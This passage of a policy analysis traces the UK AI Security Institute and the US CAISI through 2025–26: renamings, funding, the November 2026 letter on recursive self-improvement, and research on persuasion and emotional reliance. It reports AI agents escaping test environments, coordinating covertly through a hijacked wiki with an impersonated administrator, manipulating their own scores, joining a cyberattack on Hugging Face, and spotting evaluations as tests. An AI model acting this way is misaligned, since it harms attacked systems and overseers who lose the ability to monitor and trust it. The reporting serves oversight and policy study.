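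An executive order of 2 June 2026 assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews, at least while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

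Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to the White House (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but asked that CAISI be allowed to publish where possible, partly because its reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. CAISI has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt either did not cover foreign models or did not last. The secrecy that securitisation theorists warn about did occur in Washington, at least for a time. In Britain, the institute kept publishing awkward findings about American models throughout that summer and autumn.

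CAISI also had little say in the most important decision of the period, the government's restriction on exports of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Transformer, CAISI staff seem to have tested the model days before the restriction, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. The outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Transformer concluded that CAISI "has been sidelined", though it was not under threat.

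By Transformer's count, the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In the published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, so the documents are an imperfect measure of its skill. The British institute also had better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director.

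In October 2026 Trump made the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, responsible for coordinating AI policy. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, said the administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move might give those officials more influence but weaken CAISI.

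Baumgartner and Jones would expect new decision makers to arrive when officials recast a technical subject as a security matter. In Washington, these newcomers took over part of the testing and most of the decisions. In London, security agencies worked with the institute, and ministers later moved the whole body to the centre of government. The same framing can therefore strengthen a testing body or displace it, depending on whether other agencies want to use its work or do the work themselves. CAISI was more exposed to displacement because it was small and sat inside a standards agency. Burns lost the job because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had nothing to do with CAISI's name.

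The American body, CAISI, has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government began to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in autumn 2026, and that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", which suggests that the renaming was unrelated to the testing.

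### The Alan Turing Institute under the same minister

The Alan Turing Institute allows a comparison within one country and partly under one minister. Universities jointly founded it as a charity in 2015, and the government provides most of its money. Kyle could not redirect it by ministerial decision, as he could the AI Safety Institute, but he could threaten its funding.

In July 2025, five months after the Munich speech, Kyle wrote to the Turing's chair demanding that the institute focus on defence and national security and change its leadership. By August he had warned that the government might review the Turing's long-term funding in 2026. The AI Security Institute, which had already adopted the language of security, had received its four-year settlement in June. This contrast suggests that Kyle was willing to make public funding depend on a security purpose, which supports the view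 that the framing protected AISI.

However, the Turing was in trouble before Kyle intervened. In October 2024 it began a redundancy process affecting about 140 of its 440 staff, and that December 93 employees told its board they had no confidence in the executive leadership. Its 2023 strategy had already named national security as a priority, alongside health and the environment, and its partners included GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence. This suggests that doing some security work is not enough to protect a research body.

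Turing staff took their complaints about governance and internal culture to the Charity Commission in August 2025, and the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would step down. In February 2026 the Turing named George Williamson as her permanent successor. He was then head of His Majesty's Government Communications Centre, which develops technology for the intelligence agencies. In March the Charity Commission gave the trustees formal advice and closed its case without opening a statutory inquiry. A month later a review by UK Research and Innovation, the Turing's main public funder, found that it was underperforming on strategy and value for money. The reviewer wanted it "aligned to national need". Those criticisms would have endangered the Turing's funding under almost any minister, and AISI had faced nothing comparable.

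The Turing's turn to defence made research on public services less central. Health had been one of the three priorities in its 2023 strategy, but after 2025 it ranked below security. Fairness had not been one of the three, so it had less formal protection to lose. The redundancies began nine months before Kyle's letter, and the number of posts lost does not show which projects ended with them or why. But an institute told to concentrate on defence has less reason to study whether hospital software serves some patients worse than others.

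This also affects how to judge the narrowing of AISI's remit. In February 2025 Kyle assured Chi Onwurah that other government programmes would deal with bias. The national AI institute was an obvious place to do the research such programmes need, but by July he was pressing it to work on something else. Each decision can be defended separately, but together they left fewer places for research on social harms.

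### Institutes that are still called safety institutes

Several other governments have kept or adopted the name "AI Safety Institute". Canada founded its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Japan's dates from February 2024 and has about 23 staff. Australia announced its own in November 2025, with A$29.9 million over four years, although Britain had abandoned the name nine months earlier and the United States had also dropped the word "safety".

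These institutes belonged to an international network that ten countries and the European Union agreed to form in Seoul in May 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British institute became its coordinator. The new name, which contains neither "safety" nor "security", describes the work in technical terms that Canada, Japan and the United States could all accept. British ministers could have chosen similar terms in February 2025 instead of either keeping "safety" or replacing it with "security".

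The table sets the cases side by side. Dashes mark points on which there is little public evidence.

| Body | Name | Remit | Money | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | "Safety" became "Security", February 2025 | Bias removed, criminal misuse added | Small cut planned in 2025, large increase announced in 2026 | Voluntary; deeper since 2025, interrupted in September 2026 |
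| US institute, now CAISSI | "Safety" dropped, June 2025 | National security, foreign models, promotion of American AI | Flat at $10 million from Congress; $28 million requested for 2027 | Voluntary; agreements with more companies |
| Alan Turing Institute | Unchanged | Turned towards defence and national security | Long-term funding under threat from 2025 | – |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Unchanged | – | C$50 million over five years | – |
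| Japan AI Safety Institute | Unchanged | – | –; about 23 staff | – |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Founded under this name, November 2025 | – | A$29.9 million over four years | – |

America's CAISI had plenty of security and growth language and still lost directors and influence, which suggests that such language is not enough to protect a testing body. Australia funded an institute with "safety" in its name, so giving up the word does not seem to be a condition of public money. The British framing may still have helped. Canada and Australia each budgeted the equivalent of only a few million pounds a year, which a government can afford even for an institute whose name is out of favour. Britain's institute costs at least ten times as much and depends on American companies, so its ministers had more to lose by annoying the Treasury or Washington.

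The cases are not independent either. Britain and the United States renamed their institutes less than four months apart, both after JD Vance's speech in Paris. If officials in one country were copying the other, or if both were responding to the same political mood, the two renamings are closer to one piece of evidence than two. A fairer test would be an institute that had Britain's budget and early access to American models but still called itself a safety institute, and no country has one.

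## The timing of decisions and the rival explanations

No foreign institute offers a clean comparison, but the order of events in Britain gives another way to judge the framing's effect. If the framing protected the institute, its position should have improved soon after February 2025, whereas if evidence of AI's dangers did, the improvement should have followed alarming models and incidents. Ministers can react only to what they know, so the date an incident came to light matters more than the date it happened.

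| Date | Event | British decision |
|---|---|---|
| January and February 2025 | JD Vance dismisses talk of AI safety in Paris | Ministers back the institute in January and rename it in February |
| June 2025 | – | The Treasury settles the institute's budget for four years, slightly below its current level |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | Ministers warn businesses about AI-assisted cyberattacks |
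| July 2026 | Andy Burnham becomes prime minister | Burnham abolishes the science department and moves the institute to the Cabinet Office |
| Late July to September 2026 | Reports emerge of AI agents escaping test environments | Burnham promises to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda |
| September and October 2026 | The White House interrupts the institute's access to new models, then relents | The Treasury announces £120 million more for the institute |
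| Late November 2026 | A cyberattack hits the work and pensions department, and the institute writes to Burnham | Burnham proposes four guardrails, a G20 compact and a Cabinet committee |

### The reorganisation of July 2026

Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, took office in the week of 20 July 2026. Within days he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Rishi Sunak had created three years earlier, and divided its work among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) described a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which would combine Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office and contain an AI Taskforce to lead the government's strategy. This taskforce is unconnected with the 2023 one that became the institute. The Cabinet Office would take over the institute and the job of getting public bodies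 to use AI.

Officials justified these changes on the grounds of growth, prosperity and better public services, and did not mention threats. Other moves that week suggest that Burnham was not gathering security work around him. The Investment Security Unit, which checks foreign takeovers for risks to national security, moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department, and cyber security policy went to the culture department. The institute probably moved because it was part of the AI brief, not because anyone regarded it as a security body. That is awkward for the security framing but fits the growth framing better, since Burnham wanted AI strategy near him partly as a source of growth.

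There is a good case that the move raised the institute's standing. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, noted that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would now attend Cabinet, which suggested that AI remained a priority. Ball also wrote that the Government Digital Service, which put many public services online after 2011, had needed the Cabinet Office's authority to overcome reluctant departments. Burnham sent that service to the much weaker culture department, while the institute gained the Cabinet Office backing that the service had lost.

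But the institute had been close to prime ministers before, through Ian Hogarth and later Jade Leung. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described Leung's double role. These links depended on individuals, who can leave. The July move gave the institute a more durable connection to the centre of government, though another prime minister could undo it as quickly as Burnham made it.

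The case against the reorganisation is that it scattered AI policy. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported in September that the business department had taken AI growth, investment and infrastructure. The prime minister's office and the Treasury would share an AI Economics Institute. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, would chair the AI Taskforce, and Narayan would work for two departments. Nearly two months after the announcement, a few policy areas had still not been assigned to a department, and some staff did not know where they would work. Ball feared that Burnham had spread AI policy so thinly that nobody could grasp it, and quoted a consultant who expected to get nothing done before September or October.

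Some of this disruption may have affected the institute. On 7 September the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting in July had not been confirmed until that week. The reorganisation could explain the delay, but so could the institute's investigation of its own agents' misconduct in late July. At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of the abolished department.

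Both cases can be right. The institute moved up while the policy around it fragmented, so its staff could reach the prime minister more easily but had to persuade more departments when a finding called for action. The institute also did better than environmental security in Floyd's example, since it survived a change of government, kept its name and gained a better position. But nothing in the July announcement suggests that the name was the reason.

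### How models and incidents changed the politics

Mythos Preview changed the politics of AI before Burnham arrived. On 15 April 2026, two ministers told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. techUK's report on the letter, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), cited the institute's findings on Mythos.

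The Treasury was also worried about AI-assisted attacks. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* reports that the chancellor told banks to brace for a major security event after Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws. Ritchie argued in it that the case for regulating powerful models had relied on hypothetical abilities in 2024, and that Mythos had made them real. The chancellor's warning is relevant to the institute's budget because Treasury officials had their own reason to fear such attacks months before they gave the institute more money, and they would have had that reason whatever the institute was called.

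The next shock came from AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) counted three major cases of agents escaping their test environments, including the one at the institute. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. One agent edited under an administrator's username with a Latin letter replaced by a Cyrillic one. OpenAI had known about the incident for months before it became public in early September.

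The third case was the attack on Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that members of Congress were demanding urgent action. By 1 September, *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) had reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay contained. Later that month, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) found that the attack had caught the public's attention.

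These cases came to light too late for public alarm to have caused the July reorganisation, though officials might have heard something privately. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a chronology by campaigners against superhuman AI, dates OpenAI's first, partial account of the Hugging Face attack to the end of July. The institute noticed its own agents' misconduct on 28 July, six days after the Cabinet Office announced the move.

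Alarm can explain more of what came afterwards. In late September heads of state jointly called for control of frontier models, and Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*. The same month, Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain took over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. He also faced questions in the Commons after Anthropic withheld a model from the institute and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI threatening human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", so by then the language of security was broad enough to cover a warning about extinction.

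In the last week of November, a cyberattack forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. Burnham said investigations were continuing but that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools had enabled it. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, called the attack "AI-fuelled", a stronger claim than that evidence supports.

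Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of that rise could come from better reporting, since victims are more likely to suspect AI when it is widely discussed. But the rise gave Burnham a recent example of harm in Britain as he prepared to speak about AI's future.

### The letter of 29 November

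The *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, is about the use of AI to build better AI. They wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development, but that it was "highly uncertain" how far it would go. The institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, distinguishes between AI systems doing a growing share of AI research and "recursive self-improvement", in which they do all of it without human involvement.

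ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German blog, outlines the evidence in the letter. OpenAI reported that for each day its average researcher worked, AI agents did nearly six eight-hour days of work under that person's direction, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents completed almost half of the research tasks lasting several hours without help. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development, with people only supervising, against less than 1 per cent in February. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated from internal data that models were improving about twice as fast as before. OpenAI had also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, the first of its models to get that rating.

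Most of these figures come from the companies, which measure their own work using their own methods and may want to appear ahead. METR's estimate is less open to these objections, though it also relied on data that the companies chose to share.

The directors' evidence on oversight is at least as worrying. Around 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor had flagged about 100,000 records of their activity, but people had read only about 50. In the institute's test of using one model to check another, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 per cent of the known rule breaches, and 51 per cent when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

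Testing was also becoming less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra identified 85 per cent of runs as tests, although the testers had tried to disguise them, and newer models were solving hard problems with fewer visible steps for a person to check. The letter cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of oversight failing outside a test. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores, and about 700 then took part in the attack. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

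The directors also pointed out that companies use their strongest models internally for months before any government tester sees them, and may never release some of them. This is a weakness in the institute's access, because a developer could keep its promise to submit every model for testing before release and still spend months using an untested model to build its successor.

They concluded that capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They added, in a passage quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

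The AI Security Institute had therefore raised loss of control with the prime minister even after being renamed for security. Kyle had allowed for work on the subject when he renamed the institute. Its priorities had since included tracking the abilities that a model would need to evade human control, and in May 2026 it had published a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee. The November letter thus continued work that had survived the change of name.

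The security framing may have made the letter easier to write. The primer explains that automated research could bring forward the abilities needed for cyberattacks and biological misuse, and leave too little time to develop defences. Even an official who cares only about criminals and hostile states would have a reason to read it.

### Burnham's response

On Monday 30 November Burnham read two passages of the letter to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister about policy. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out four guardrails on which Burnham wanted international agreement:

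- people can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The institute would publish proposals for international standards before the coming G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham hoped to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The institute would also offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The committee could repair some of the damage from July by giving the departments that now share AI policy a place to settle their disagreements.

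Burnham used bolder language than the institute had in writing. He said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed the second phrase to the letter, but the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that it was Burnham's own.

Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, asked whether the companies would accept the guardrails, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about its safety work. Burnham replied that people in the industry had said intervention was needed. He had asked companies to be open but had announced no legal duty to comply.

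The letter lent authority to a policy change that was already under way. Burnham had made his G20 promise in September, had taken "considerable advice" before the hearing, and had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors dated their letter. Byrne added that the guardrails echoed his committee's report from two weeks earlier. Still, Burnham chose to rely on the institute when he could have relied on the intelligence agencies or his scientific advisers. He called it a "global asset" and credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it.

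### Which explanation fits which decision

The main reason for the institute's position in late 2026 might be the framing, real danger from AI, the institute's skilled staff or ministers' wish to stay close to Washington. The table shows which of the main decisions an observer would have expected under each explanation. One cell is blank because the renaming was part of the framing, so it cannot be evidence of the framing's effects.

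| Decision | Framing | Real danger | Skilled staff | Alignment with Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name, bias dropped, February 2025 | – | Partly | No | Yes |
| Small budget cut, June 2025 | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Move to the Cabinet Office, July 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| White House request to withhold models, September 2026 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Extra £120 million, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
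| Guardrails and Cabinet committee, November 2026 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |

The danger of AI is the explanation that best fits the dates. Ministers gave the institute modest support in 2025, when few people outside the field were alarmed, and generous support in late 2026, when many were. Danger also explains why the White House wanted to examine new models before an ally did. It was a motive from the start. Sunak recalled in The Star that the heads of three AI companies had warned him in 2023 that the pace of development surprised even them.

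But the growing danger from AI does not explain which institutions benefited from it. American officials faced the same models and incidents, yet they gave much of the testing to the intelligence agencies and only a minor role to their own institute. Nor does the danger explain why ministers dropped bias from the British institute's remit in February 2025, because a growing threat from hackers does not make a biased hiring model less harmful.

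The institute's skill helps explain why it in particular benefited. After it tested Mythos, the science secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). When ministers became frightened, they already had a team that could give them useful information. But skill builds up slowly, so it cannot by itself explain a budget that fell in one year and jumped in the next. It also does not easily explain why the institute received a large increase within three months of losing control of the agents it was testing in July 2026. Either ministers forgave the lapse because the institute's record was otherwise good, or their fear of the technology outweighed it.

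Alignment with Washington best explains the renaming, which came soon after Vance's speech, but it explains little of what followed. In April 2026 Kendall announced that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominated. In September the White House cut off the institute's early access anyway. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) had written in Burnham's first week that he would struggle to balance priorities at home with a harsher world abroad, and the guardrails look like an attempt to lead other countries rather than merely follow the United States. But Burnham took care to describe "guardrails" as President Trump's word, so he may have thought that Washington's position had shifted too.

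The remaining explanation is the framing. It fits the October award, which the Treasury justified by security and growth, but if the framing were powerful in itself, we would expect a better result than a cut four months after ministers adopted it. The July reorganisation gives some support to the growth half of the framing and almost none to the security half. The November letter is a weak test because the framing fits almost any outcome. If the institute had ignored loss of control, people would have said that its new name had narrowed its work. Since it did not ignore the subject, they can say that security was broad enough to include it.

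The most plausible explanation is that danger moved ministers to act in 2026, and that they turned to the institute because of its skill. The framing gave them familiar words for what they were doing. It could have mattered more only between Vance's speech and the arrival of Mythos, when a safety body was out of fashion and had few frightening results to show. A deep cut in June 2025 might have left Britain without a team able to test Mythos ten months later. If the word "security" prevented such a cut, it helped the institute greatly, but there is no public evidence that anyone proposed one.

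## What the institute studied and which harms it left out

When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said that its work would not change and that it would not focus on bias. Its staff have since published more about AI's effects on people and society than before, but they have not studied bias, and there is little sign that another public body has taken it up.

### What the institute has published

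The table sorts by subject the posts listed on AISI's blog from February 2024 to October 2026. Each post counts once, under the subject its title and one-line summary suggest.

| Subject | Before 14 February 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 | 9 |
| Biology and chemistry | 1 | 2 |
| Crime | 0 | 3 |
| Loss of control and alignment | 2 | 18 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1 | 6 |
| Social effects | 2 | 8 |
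| Bias | 0 | 0 |
| Partnerships, methods, tools and mixed subjects | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, a July 2026 post about models that cheat in cyber tests is counted here as loss of control, though it could count as cyber. Moving a few posts to other categories would not change the main results.

The institute posted about social effects more often in the later period, with eight posts in about twenty months compared with two in about a year. Their share of all posts rose slightly, from 8 to 11 per cent. Without the table's bottom row, the share falls from two posts in seven to eight in 46, but seven posts are too few to support any conclusion. Posts on loss of control and alignment increased the most, although some readers of the February 2025 press release thought the institute had given up that subject.

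A count of posts is a crude measure, because a post may announce either a new partnership or a trial with thousands of participants. It also misses unpublished work. In *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025), AISI wrote that it could not publish the full scope of its methods and aims, and it gave no details of its work on "dual-use science", knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The two posts on biology and chemistry therefore understate that work. Studies of chatbot users are much safer to publish, so the blog probably overstates social research's share of the institute's work. AISI (2025) described the ten papers it took to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as ranging from safeguards against misuse to loss of control.

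Even so, the institute shows no sign of the general retreat into secrecy that securitisation theory would predict. It has published more posts a month under its new name, and it still gives away software for testing models, as it has since April 2024.

The agenda is a better guide to the remit than the blog. It listed six kinds of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last two are social, and societal resilience was new for 2025. Staff said they chose risks that met three criteria: the risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, advanced AI made it worse, and a government body was well placed to reduce it. Bias was not on the list, though the first criterion would not obviously exclude it.

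### How AI changes people's political opinions

The institute's best-known social study since the renaming is about persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* that December, reported three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The team included Chris Summerfield, the institute's research director for societal impacts, and other institute staff.

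Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement, then discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants then rated the statement again, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no such conversation.

A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41 per cent more than a 200-word message by the same model, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing in training added about 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably of equal size, differed by twice that amount because OpenAI had refined them differently.

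The researchers also showed how someone with few resources could make a small model more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had a small, freely available model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that scored highest. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

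Personal information added less than one point to the models' persuasive effect in these experiments, although many people fear that AI will persuade voters by tailoring arguments to each of them. Facts, or apparent facts, worked better. Models told to fill their arguments with information were 27 per cent more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, but their claims were less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would have an effect of 15.9 points, with nearly a third of the claims inaccurate.

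These are large effects, but the participants were paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how many people would choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for nine minutes. Another of the institute's studies is more reassuring. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, about 13 per cent of eligible British voters used a chatbot to look up election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a randomised comparison, people who researched political issues with AI ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet themselves.

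The persuasion study is only partial evidence that the remit stayed broad. Its data collection began in December 2024, before the renaming, but continued afterwards, since the last experiment used a model from late March 2025. The study also fits the security framing quite well, because a foreign state could use a persuasive model to stir up unrest, a danger that Hackenburg and colleagues mention.

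### Emotional reliance on chatbots

The institute's research on emotional reliance fits the security framing less easily, because people can become attached to a chatbot even when no attacker is involved. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a survey of 2,028 people chosen to match the British population. A third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year; 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily.

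Staff also studied an online forum for users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Members normally wrote about 33 posts an hour. During one outage the rate rose more than thirtyfold, and many members described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. People who post on such a forum are probably among the most attached users, so their reactions are weak evidence about the average user.

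The survey was the opening stage of a trial that could provide better evidence of cause and effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), the same 2,028 people talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 talked to it only once. The researchers directly adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. Participants could not undo this by asking the model to behave differently, and the researchers could measure the effect of each increase in warmth.

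At first people found the warmer versions more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had fallen to 4 points. Their attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month people became sadder at the end of their conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. Those who had used the warmer versions were also keener to seek AI companionship in future.

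About 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. They calculated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal and emotional matters. Using a warm version for a month did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health.

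A moderately warm model produced the most attachment, and commercial models are moving towards that level. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming steadily more relationship-seeking. They also found that most people who used AI for company turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the attachment finding applies to frontier AI and a developer could act on it.

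The institute's May 2025 agenda listed the effects of "relationship-seeking" models as a subject for future research, so the institute chose to pursue this work under its new name. The agenda presented emotional bonds partly as an opening for manipulation, which makes them sound more like a security problem, but the harm that Kirk and colleagues measured involves no manipulation. Staff kept studying a social harm after ministers had stopped mentioning such harms, which by Carpenter's reasoning suggests that the institute had some autonomy.

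### Crime and alignment

The criminal misuse team is the clearest addition to the remit. With the Home Office and the police, it works out how criminals might use a model and where the model would help them more than an ordinary internet search. It then tests whether models provide that help. For one test, staff wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement. Some requests were openly criminal, and others could have had an innocent purpose. Staff reworded the requests many times, gave them to several models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial help, slight help or a refusal.

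AISI conceded that these early tests covered only text, used one message at a time and measured whether a model would help, without checking whether the help would have worked. By spring 2026 staff had published a way to measure how much models assist with three kinds of fraud and cybercrime, and had described their work with other parts of government to prevent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

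This team's work suggests that the institute did not turn away from everyday harms entirely. The security framing brought in some common harms, provided that a criminal was responsible for them. A pensioner is far more likely to lose money to a fraudster than to suffer a biological attack, yet the 2023 launch paper had mentioned neither fraud nor child abuse among its testing priorities.

Alignment research grew even more, mainly through grants. The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million to fund research on making AI systems act as people intend. By February 2026, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, funding had reached £27 million and the project had chosen 60 of more than 800 proposals. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system that proposes explanations and checks them without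 pursuing goals of its own. Another went to economists who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, to see whether their methods can help control AI.

Much of the £27 million came from outside the institute. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers included Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the Canadian and Australian governments. The total therefore reflects the coalition the institute had built, and only partly its own spending. Companies whose models the institute tests are also helping to pay for one of its programmes. They benefit from the research too, since a developer can use any method that makes its models more reliable.

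The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* justified the project by saying that alignment builds public trust in technologies that are improving public services and creating jobs. Ministers could defend alignment research in terms of growth even though it is abstract and may take years to produce anything useful. They could have made the same case more easily for research on bias.

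### Grants before and after the renaming

The institute's other grants show more directly how its priorities changed. Its first programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, predates the renaming. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* announced the programme in May 2024 to fund research on how society could adapt to AI. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* invited applications that October. In it, the institute said it wanted to look beyond individual models to the wider risks of using them in schools, hospitals and banks, and suggested misinformation and changes in the labour market as topics. Tom Quinn reported that the first phase was worth £4 million.

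The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, three weeks after the renaming. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, ministers said the fund would focus on areas "critical to the UK's national security". Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists the fund's subjects as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience.

| Programme | Opened | Money | Size of grants | Subjects |
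|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | October 2024 | £4 million in the first phase | Up to £200,000 | Effects of AI on workplaces, public services, information and privacy |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million by February 2026, partly from outside funders | Up to £1 million | Alignment |

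The systemic grants programme was devoted entirely to society's response to AI, which became one of four subjects in the Challenge Fund that followed. If the institute split the fund equally among them, societal resilience would get £1.25 million, less than a third of what the systemic grants had offered. This is only an illustration, because the institute has not published such a split. The Alignment Project's stated maximum grant is five times as large as that of either of the other programmes.

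The systemic grants survived the change of name. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 winners in April 2025, chosen from more than 300 applications. The winning projects included training for trade union members on the risks of AI, a study of AI in court decisions, and work to stop AI from revealing where a photograph was taken. Ministers had planned to confirm the winners in January, so reviewers may have made most of their choices before the renaming. The institute had called this the first phase of the programme, but AISI's *Grants* later recorded that applications had closed and did not mention a second. If there was no second phase, more than half of the £8.5 million was not spent on its original purpose, though the institute may have moved it to other social research.

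Officials also used growth language about the systemic grants before the institute was renamed. The UK government opened the grants with a press release titled *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. In October 2024 officials used growth to justify studying misinformation and job losses, and five months later to justify a fund for national security. Growth can justify either a broad remit or a narrow one, so the security framing is more likely to explain why the grants narrowed.

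### The objection to dropping bias

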